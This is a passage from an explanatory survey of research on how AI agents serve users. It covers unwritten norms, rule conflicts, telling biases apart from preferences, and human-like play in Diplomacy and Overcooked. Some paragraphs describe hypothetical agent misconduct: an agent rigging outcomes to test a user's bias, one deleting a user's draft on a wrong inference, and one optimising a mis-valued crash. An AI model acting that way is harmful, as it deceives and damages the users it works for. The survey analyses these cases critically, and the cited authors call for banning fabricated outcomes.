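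Their proposal is a formal sketch without an experiment, and it does not settle how to measure preferences, which baseline to use or how large the budget should be. Each limit can also fail on its own. In retrospect, a person judges a change by the preferences she ends up with, so Bob the believer would endorse his own conversion. The budget might prevent this, but it could also block help for someone with an addiction, whose preferences ought to change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. They also expect the problem to get harder with several users, who also change one another's preferences.

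### Vague rules and hard cases

A trader could get round Ada's limit by offering her agent ten tosses that each win 11 or lose 10. No single toss breaks the rule, but she could lose 100 in total. Ada could add a weekly limit, though no list of rules will cover every case.

Longer sets of rules can also conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models. All five failed the check on 1.1 percent of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1 percent of requests where the five disagreed strongly. Three language models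 judged the answers, but they often interpreted the specification differently, and any two of them agreed only about 70 percent of the time. The requests were designed to force conflicts, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat a rule as a stored agreement that saves people from negotiating each case afresh. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the affected neighbours have consented to a late New Year's Eve party. An agent that understood the ban as an agreement between neighbours would have grounds for making an exception. Levine and colleagues therefore want agents to apply rules in ordinary cases and to simulate what the affected people would agree to in unusual or important ones. One way to score an agreement is to multiply everyone's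 gains. If two people divide 100, an equal split scores 50 × 50 = 2,500 and an 80:20 split scores 1,600, although the total is the same.

Levine and colleagues tested this on 240 cases that an agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner is out of reach. In half of the cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to reason from rules did well on the first half and poorly on the second. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text, and models that chose between the methods fell in between. But Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and took the ideal negotiated answer as correct. The experiment shows that models can reason this way, but not that the affected people would accept the results.

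Simulated negotiation also needs a model of the person. Suppose a bet could lose 60 but would protect Ada against a likely loss of 500 elsewhere. Her agent can make an exception to the norm only if it predicts that she would agree. In a simulated bargain over 100, suppose the agent values Ada's share at its square root, because she is cautious, and her partner's share at face value. The product of these two values is highest when she gets 33 and her partner gets 67. Someone must still decide whether the simulation should use her actual caution or a corrected version, and following norms was supposed to avoid that decision.

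The best reply is that the agent now needs the model in fewer cases. It can often ask Ada instead of guessing, and she can forbid exceptions to some rules. The ban on unauthorised bets, for instance, protects her only if the agent can't override it by assuming she would consent.

### Norms that nobody has written down

People also expect newcomers to pick up unwritten norms, an ability that *Reading the Room* (2026) describes as largely overlooked in alignment research. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in simulated places such as cafés and shops. A newcomer must complete a task in a community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as queuing in a zigzag. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red X marks them for everyone to see.

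After 200 steps of practice, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, and in 90.7 percent when Li and colleagues told it the norm. It could usually follow a norm it knew, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. People reached 88.0 percent, though this figure counts only the best performance on each norm.

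The models learned mostly from their own violations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a norm that didn't exist and followed it while other characters made 173 moves that contradicted it without being penalized. It revised its belief only after it was penalized itself. An agent that has to break a care home's norms in order to learn them will upset residents. Learning may be easier in real places because models already know many common norms, but it may also be harder because people seldom correct a newcomer so promptly and clearly. Until models get better at learning by watching, designers have good reason to write the important norms down.

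### Who sets the norms

Agreed norms can be bad when the people they affect are left out of the agreement. Traders might agree, without consulting customers, that their agents may exploit customers' fear of losses to charge them more. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that even an inclusive negotiation can endorse bad values if the participants hold them. Where bribery is normal, for example, people might agree that agents should help with it. Kazeev and Phan would instead set a minimum standard in advance. An agent should be competent at its task while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and people could adapt the rest.

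Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require more than majority support for a norm. They want standards that designers can justify to each affected person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, and they would sometimes give extra weight or a veto to those with most at stake. A norm that lets traders profit from fear would probably fail that test. If people can't agree, each can use their own agent, as long as it does little harm to others. For agents that do affect others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people can agree on at least minimal safety standards, which they argue is easier than agreeing on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

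These replies depend on conditions for a fair agreement that the negotiators don't set themselves, so they bring the two positions closer together. But Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard would not protect people from every use of their biases. Their honesty constraint forbids false and misleading statements but allows framing and emphasis. A partner that truthfully described 100 ventures at once to get Ada's signature might satisfy it. To prevent this, Ada would need a further rule about how the partner may present its offers, such as a requirement to describe a single venture too.

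## Whether a bias can be told apart from a preference by watching behaviour

When Ada turns down a coin toss that would win her 110 or lose her 100, she may want the money and misjudge the bet, or she may understand the bet and prefer not to worry. An agent that serves her idealised preferences needs to know which, because it should accept the bet in the first case and refuse it in the second.

An agent can't tell a person's biases from her preferences just by watching her for longer and in more situations. It also has to make assumptions that it can't learn from her behaviour. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of the available kind could tell two explanations apart.

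### Many explanations for the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner. The reward gives each action in each situation a value, and the planner turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including her biases. To make the autonomous agent's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her further would add nothing.

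Even then, every possible reward fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does exactly what the person does. Suppose Ada always prefers tea to juice and juice to coffee. Here are three explanations:

| | Tea | Juice | Coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer | 3 | 2 | 1 | Takes the drink with the highest value |
| Avoider | −3 | −2 | −1 | Takes the drink with the lowest value |
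| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed order: tea, juice, coffee |

All three predict the same choice from every menu. As the pursuer and the avoider show, if you reverse the sign of every value and also make the planner do the opposite, the behaviour stays the same. The difference matters once an agent chooses for Ada. If it tries to get her the drink with the highest value, it will bring her tea if she is the pursuer and coffee if she is the avoider.

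Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every value in the table is harmless because it does not change what an agent would do. Two rewards can also lead a rational person to the same action in one situation but different actions in another, so observing more situations helps. But the pursuer and the avoider make the same choice from every menu, and an agent that picks the wrong one does the opposite of what Ada wants.

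An agent can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Suppose the right decision about a bet is worth 1 to Ada and the wrong one −1, and the agent has no idea which is right. Whichever it picks, it may lose 2 relative to the best result. If it picks either with equal probability, it loses 1 on average, whichever decision is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, while every reward remains possible, no policy can guarantee an average loss below half of the largest possible loss.

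### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations. A formal version of this rule measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The avoider's program is the pursuer's program with two reversals added, so the two are almost equally long, even though the avoider looks like a needlessly complicated theory of Ada.

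Explaining Ada's behaviour as pure habit is even simpler. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything she does is a million characters long. Any planner and reward that together explain her behaviour also reproduce it when run, so they can't be much shorter than that. The habit explanation is the same program plus a short instruction to value everything at zero, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

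An explanation that a psychologist would accept must also include which parts of Ada's behaviour are mistakes, and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the explanation longer. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect what people will pay for goods, and apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation is longer but don't prove it. Even if they are wrong, the sensible explanation is only as short as the absurd ones.

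The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character, but they would first have to know which explanation is sensible.

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) responds to a reader's objection to the proof. The reader accepted that the formulas are equally simple, but suspected that a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome is simpler than one who is reliably incompetent at pursuing a bad one. Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation that observers choose, not a fact about the person. This claim is stronger than the proof requires, because someone can believe that Ada's brain contains facts about what she wants and still accept that her behaviour doesn't reveal them.

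People judge each other's preferences all the time, though, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't get from observation. One might be that people usually act fairly sensibly, given what they want.

That assumption rules out the avoider, but it doesn't determine whether Ada refused the coin toss because of a bias or a preference. She would be acting fairly sensibly if she wanted money but gave losses too much weight, or if she disliked risk and made no mistake. If the agent chooses whichever explanation makes her more rational, it will treat her refusal as a preference, and it will treat every other stable bias as a preference too.

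### A user with distorted perceptions

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result similar to the theorem that relies on people who always do the opposite of what they want. Their result is harder to dismiss because it concerns a much more ordinary person.

Their user repeatedly chooses among options with fixed success rates that she doesn't know. Suppose the options are two restaurants, and a success is a meal that is good for her. She has a range of beliefs about each restaurant and updates them after every meal. Before each choice, she draws one plausible success rate for each restaurant from her current beliefs and goes to the one with the higher draw. This method, Thompson sampling, favours options that have done well but still tries uncertain ones. The observer sees only where she eats, not how good the meals were or what she thought of them.

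A biased user reasons in the same way from distorted evidence. She perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If a restaurant's true success rate is μ, the rate she perceives is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose restaurant A succeeds 40 percent of the time and restaurant B 60 percent, with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8. The perceived rates are

- A: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56
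- B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

The worse restaurant now looks better, so she will come to favour A. An unbiased user whose true success rates are 0.56 at A and 0.44 at B will do the same. Biechy and colleagues prove that every sequence of choices is exactly as likely from one user as from the other:

1. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to choose A first.
2. Whichever restaurant they choose, they are equally likely to perceive a success there.
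3. If they have perceived the same results, they hold the same beliefs, so their next choices have the same probabilities too.
4. The argument repeats for every later round.

No test based on choices alone can distinguish a bias from a preference better than guessing. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, standard classifiers were right 50 percent of the time.

Either mistake by the agent leaves the user worse off. If she is biased and the agent trusts her choices, it sends her to A, and she gets 0.2 fewer good meals per visit. If the agent corrects for a bias she doesn't have, it sends her to B, and she gets 0.12 fewer.

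These numbers describe someone who perceives most good meals as bad and most bad meals as good. If u and v are the same for every option, the order flips only when v is larger than u. A user with u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 perceives rates of 0.66 and 0.74, so she still learns that B is better, though more slowly. But a milder distortion can also mislead a user if it favours one option. The same proof works when u and v differ between restaurants. A user who perceives half the bad meals at her favourite place as good would perceive a success rate of 0.4 as 0.7.

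The theorem also assumes that the observer doesn't know the true success rates. An agent often knows them when success means a punctual flight, but rarely when it means an enjoyable meal. Everyone knows the odds of Ada's coin toss, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does, because the observer is uncertain about what she values.

### The confirmation trap

The distortion in that theorem does not depend on what the user believes, but confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already thinks, gets stronger as she becomes more confident. In the main simulation by Biechy and colleagues, a user who expects an option to succeed with probability m notices a failure there with probability (1 − m)², and otherwise perceives it as a success.

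Suppose she starts at m = 2/3, so she notices one failure in nine. Each perceived success makes her more confident. After seven of them, m is 0.9 and she notices one failure in a hundred. If she keeps going to a restaurant where half of her meals are bad, she has only about an 18 percent chance of ever noticing a bad one, because her chance of noticing falls so fast.

Her growing confidence also makes her less likely to try anything else. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on her initial beliefs, she has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever, which they call a confirmation trap. In one simulation, the four options had success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and users started with a good opinion of the first and a poor opinion of the others. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user got stuck on the first option. Measured against always choosing the best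 option, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

To an observer, someone in this trap looks like someone with a strong, settled preference. An agent that learned from her choices would keep recommending the same option, giving her less reason to try another. It is still unknown whether choices alone could expose confirmation bias, because the proof that two users act identically covers only fixed distortions. A user with confirmation bias might, for instance, reveal it by settling on an option suspiciously early.

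### Staged failures

Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose strong confirmation bias by making a particular option fail whenever the user chooses it. An unbiased user loses faith in the option and stops choosing it, while a biased user perceives failures as successes and keeps choosing it.

In the main test, the user's initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen the option succeed five times and fail once, so she expects it to succeed 5/6 of the time. She expects the two alternatives to succeed 33 and 38 percent of the time. After 16 staged failures, an unbiased user lowers her estimate for the option to 5/22, or 23 percent, and prefers both alternatives to it. A biased user who perceived all 16 failures as successes raises her estimate to 21/22, or 95 percent.

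If the observer could also force the user to keep choosing the option, it needed about 16 rounds to tell the two types apart with 95 percent accuracy. If it had to wait for the user to choose the option, it needed 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered an average of 9.6 staged failures instead of 16.1. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, at 260 rounds.

The users in this test were extremely biased, and at the start they noticed only about one staged failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that users noticed about one in nine, the version with forced choices reached the target in 24 rounds, while the version without them did not reach it within 600.

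Staged failures may reveal nothing about a fixed distortion. If a biased user never perceives a failure as a success (v = 0), she sees a staged failure exactly as an unbiased user would. With v = 0.8, as in the restaurant example, she would perceive most of the staged failures as good meals and so react differently from an unbiased user. But Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify such a user.

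The test also requires the observer to know how confident the user was at the start. An unbiased user who has had 500 good meals out of 600 at a restaurant will still expect 81 percent of its meals to be good after 16 more bad ones, so she will keep going there. An observer who didn't know about the first 600 meals would wrongly conclude from the test that she is biased.

Such a test would harm real users. If Ada's agent rigged 16 coin tosses against her, she would lose 1,600. Biechy and colleagues think that even 16 failures in a row would cause severe frustration and loss of trust, or drive users away. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and would allow tests only with consent, at low stakes and with counter-evidence that users can check. An honest agent could show the user a record of her real results and see whether she changes her mind. This would be slower, because the agent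 would have to wait for real failures, but it would also help her if she was biased.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have an agent learn people's biases. Their example is a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, allows a month and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An agent that attributed the delay to present bias instead might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

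Shah and colleagues simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid temptation, or were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would work. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The agent trained a neural network on 8,000 examples of behaviour to imitate how a person planned. It then searched for the rewards that best explained what the person did, given this way of planning.

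Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. In every version, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the agent also knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. In another, it knew none of the rewards but started from a network trained to plan perfectly, because they assumed that people plan nearly perfectly. The table shows the share of the available reward that an agent could collect by relying on the rewards it had inferred, averaged over all types of people.

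| What the agent did | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed random errors (the Boltzmann-rational model) | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the bias, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

With neither kind of help, the agent learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted, but it predicted their actions better than the agent that started from perfect planning. When the walls of the grid changed, it correctly predicted 72 percent of the moves of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64 percent for the other agent. A designer who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

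Learning the bias also reduced the agent's reward, because the neural network planned only approximately. When people planned perfectly, an agent that assumed so and used an exact method collected 98.1 percent of the reward, while an agent that learned how they planned collected about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. A better network could reduce the loss, but it would still need the assumptions.

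Those assumptions are harder to justify outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. To know the reward in some tasks, a designer also has to know what people want in them. An experimenter can pay people for each success, but must then assume that they care only about the payment.

People may also get better at a task while the agent watches them, which makes their biases harder to tell apart from their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who start out making mistakes and gradually approach good decisions. They prove that an observer can infer such a person's preferences reliably in some settings but not in others. Confirmation bias poses a worse problem because practice can strengthen it.

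### What a known bias reveals

In a simulated merging task with four possible sets of preferences, Chan and colleagues found that an agent that knows a driver's bias can learn more about her goals if she is short-sighted than if she is far-sighted. Identifying the right set with certainty would give the agent 1.386 units of information, twice the 0.693 it would get from the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

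| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred to true preferences (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The agent learned almost nothing from watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead gave it about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

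Random errors can reveal how strong a preference is. Someone who never makes a mistake always chooses tea over coffee, whether tea is worth 1 more to her or 3 more. If she instead follows the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, she chooses tea 73 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second.

Chan and colleagues gave their agent the right model of the bias, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The two results are compatible because biased choices become good evidence of what someone wants if a designer can learn about the bias from another source.

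Chan and colleagues explain that they didn't test this on people because, to score the agent's guesses, they would have needed to know what the participants really wanted. They could have found that out only by making assumptions about the participants' biases, and the experiment would not have revealed whether those assumptions were wrong.

### Small errors in the human model

No designer will have a perfect model of a bias, so the harm caused by small errors in the model matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one about this.

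An alarming result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose goals the agent would get badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the agent observed. A real driver's differences from the model are unlikely to fall on exactly those angles.

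The reassuring result limits the damage:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

Here c measures how sharply a person's choices distinguish between similar rewards. The model's error is a standard measure of how far its probabilities are from the true ones, given what the person really wants. If the true chance of a choice is 60 percent and the model gives it 50 percent, this error is about 0.02. With c = 1, the average squared error in the reward is then at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the average squared error.

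The result holds only if, roughly, making an option more valuable never makes people switch away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, and warn that a designer who relies on the limit in such a case could get a very bad answer without realising it.

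Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the players, then gave an agent a series of human models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the agent inferred where the pad was. This is encouraging, but the game had a clear goal, so the crashes were clearly mistakes rather than preferences.

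Hong and colleagues assume that the right human model leads to a single answer about the reward, so their results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's. A designer also can't measure the error in the formula from behaviour alone, because that requires knowing what the person wants. Accurate predictions can't replace that measurement, since an agent in Shah's experiment predicted well but inferred worthless rewards.

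A small error in the reward can also grow once an agent acts on it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings as people do, but gives the fourth, which causes a crash, a value of 1 instead of 0. The harder the agent optimises, the more certain the crash becomes. The example shows only that such an error is possible, and a tight enough version of Hong's limit would exclude an error that large. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that ambiguity and errors in the human model will probably never disappear completely, except perhaps in very narrow tasks.

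### Where the missing information could come from

Designers can state their assumptions so that others can challenge them. For example, Horter and colleagues say they assume people have true preferences that a bias can hide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would dispute this, because they think people often construct their preferences when a choice comes up. If they are right, there may be no hidden preference about the coin toss for the agent to find.

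An observer could look at how a person decides as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check her code to see whether she had calculated the odds or studied Bob. But this would work only if the labels in the code were accurate, and we have no such labels for the human brain.

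Asking people what they want is much easier than inferring it from their choices. The theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too, and a sufficiently strange planner could make Ada say the opposite of what she wants. But the agent need only assume that people are usually sincere about their wishes. Preferring simpler explanations then becomes useful. If Ada says she wants tea and also chooses it, the agent can rule out the explanation that she speaks sincerely but always acts against her wishes.

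Regret can help in a similar way if the agent assumes that people who regret how they made a decision have usually made a real mistake. *Normative assumptions* describes such regret as one reason people see themselves as partly irrational. But the assumption would not help with a user in a confirmation trap, who has noticed almost no failures and so has nothing to regret.

The agent can also ask Ada questions before it acts. The proofs in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) assume that, whatever the user answers, a question with m possible answers reduces the probability of the explanations that would mislead the agent to at most 1/m of what it was. Three questions with four possible answers each would then reduce it to at most 1/64 of its original value. But the proofs also assume truthful, error-free answers, and Ada's answers may depend on how the agent describes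 the bet. The agent could ask the same question in two different ways and rely on her answer only if it stays the same.

If her answers conflict, the agent still has to decide whether to accept the coin toss, but it can do so without being sure why she refuses. If her refusal is a bias, declining the bet costs her 5 on average. If it is a real preference, accepting the bet is as bad for her as losing about 21, by the prospect-theory formula. If q is the probability that it is a real preference, accepting is better only when 5(1 − q) is greater than 21q, so q must be below about 19 percent. The agent should therefore decline unless it is more than about 81 percent sure her refusal is a mistake, and watching her turn down more bets can't make it that sure.

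## Evidence from games on whether people do better with human-like agents

An agent can play a game well with people without knowing which of their choices are mistakes, and the score measures how well it plays with them. Researchers have therefore used games to test how much an agent needs to know about people and how closely it should play like them.

### Why self-play is safe against a single opponent

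Self-play can work without any information about people, yet it has produced agents that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some policy guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. If the game is balanced, an agent with this policy won't lose on average. A sound self-play method will find such a policy given enough computing power.

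In rock-paper-scissors, the safe policy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Against a person who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, this policy breaks even on average. An agent that predicted the habit and always played paper would gain an average of 0.25 per round, but it would lose every round if the person noticed and switched to scissors. Using self-play to find the safe policy therefore gains nothing from people's habits, but it requires no information about them.

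This protection disappears when the players share a payoff. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that will earn it 3 if its opponent replies well, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that could earn both players 8, but its partner blunders and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

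A partner who never makes mistakes can also cause problems. In the corridor, two people who have learned different conventions will bump into each other. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because every safe policy guarantees the same result against every opponent.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison, because people play it in a two-player and a seven-player version. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

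Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, the harder side.

They then trained DORA for the seven-player game and tested it against other programs. In a draw, the surviving players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, for example, they score 61, 24 and 15 percent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each. They mainly compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games and also looked one turn ahead.

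| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent whose self-play began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent whose self-play began from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among the human-like programs, and each of those programs did terribly when it played with six DORAs. Even two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't cooperate with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues think each run settles on its own way of cooperating, which outsiders can't join. The agent in the last two rows considered only moves proposed by a network trained on human games. This restriction helped it among human-like programs but not among DORAs.

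The comparison supports giving an agent information about how people play, at least when it needs allies, but it doesn't show that the agent should share people's weaknesses. DORA also scored an above-average 22.8 percent against six copies of a weaker program that only imitated people, so a self-play agent can sometimes win by skill alone.

### A penalty for playing unlike people

The simplest way to use human games is to train a network to imitate them, but the network usually plays worse than the people it imitates. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites a chess program trained on the games of players rated 1900 to 1999, which plays below their level except in very fast games. It has learned their usual moves but doesn't plan ahead as they do.

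Their algorithm for Diplomacy, piKL, uses the imitation as an anchor. It looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is the policy that imitates people, and D measures the distance between the two policies:

D(π, τ) = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a))

This distance is zero if the agent chooses every action exactly as often as the imitation does. It grows when the agent often does things that people rarely do. The parameter λ sets how much the distance matters compared with the reward.

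For a single decision with fixed rewards r(a), the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(r(a)/λ). Suppose people choose attack A 90 percent of the time and attack B 10 percent of the time, even though B has a slightly higher reward (0.6 against 0.5).

| λ | Chance that the agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

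With a high λ the agent copies people, including their preference for the worse attack. With a low λ it takes the better one. (If people chose every action equally often, the formula would reduce to the Boltzmann-rational model, with β equal to 1/λ.)

Even a small λ can matter when several conventions earn the same reward. Suppose two copies of an agent meet in the corridor, and 90 percent of people keep right. Both conventions earn a reward of 1. Always keeping right has a distance of 0.105 from human behaviour, and always keeping left has a distance of 2.303. With λ = 0.01, keeping right is worth 0.999 in total and keeping left 0.977, so the human convention scores higher. Training may still not reach it, because if both copies have already settled on the left, either would bump into the other by switching alone.

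Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty while the agent was choosing its moves. In Diplomacy, the agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better than an agent that searched without the penalty and scored about 5 percent more. DORA's policy correctly predicted only 29.1 percent of people's orders.

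### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into self-play as well. On a typical turn, their agent, Diplodocus, works out what would happen if each player's λ were drawn at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. Players with a high λ stay close to human habits, while those with a low λ mostly pursue points. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so it models the others as playing more like humans than it does. On the first turn, it uses a higher λ so that its openings look more like human ones.

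They tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, the latter trained to play a best response to an imitation of people. The ranks below are based on Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of opponents, and include only the 43 people and agents that played at least five games.

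| Agent | Rank | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points |

"High" and "Low" refer to the values of λ in training. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

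These results favour agents that predict people without fully sharing their habits. BRBot is the purest example, since it is not penalised for playing unlike people, and it still beat most of the human participants. Diplodocus may have done better because its model of people was better. BRBot learned to exploit an imitation of human play that makes blunders real players would avoid. But Bakhtin and colleagues note that the error margins are too wide to separate Diplodocus clearly from BRBot or from the best people. The gap was much clearer in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent.

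The tournament shows that an agent does better when it understands people, but it doesn't show that people do better with such an agent. The scores in a game of Diplomacy always add up to 100 percent, so when Diplodocus-High took 27 percent, the six people shared the other 73, or about 12.2 percent each. People did slightly better in games with DORA, the agent that understood them least, averaging 14.5 percent each.

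*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes how the same kind of penalty can keep self-play close to human driving behaviour. But to test whether people benefit from a human-like partner, researchers need a task in which both sides succeed or fail together.

### Overcooked and the human model

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both get the same reward for each delivery. The cooks can get in each other's way, and in some kitchens they have to pass ingredients across a counter.

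The 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues made the game a standard test. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained a network on one set to imitate people, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to work with that network. They trained a second imitation network on the other set and used it in place of a person in the tests.

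Self-play agents, which learn without taking people into account, did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person. An agent that learned to respond to a model of human play did far better with the simulated person. An agent that only imitated people generally scored between the two.

The effect was weaker when 60 real people each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people learned to work around an inflexible partner. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way, while the agent trained with the human model could lead or follow.

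Clashing conventions may not have been the main problem, though. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately and then paired them up. They also trained agents that started each practice game partway through, from situations that had come up in games between agents that had not trained together. These agents still practised only with themselves, so they had no chance to develop conventions with one another.

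| Kitchen | Score with own copy | Score with a stranger | Score with a stranger after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

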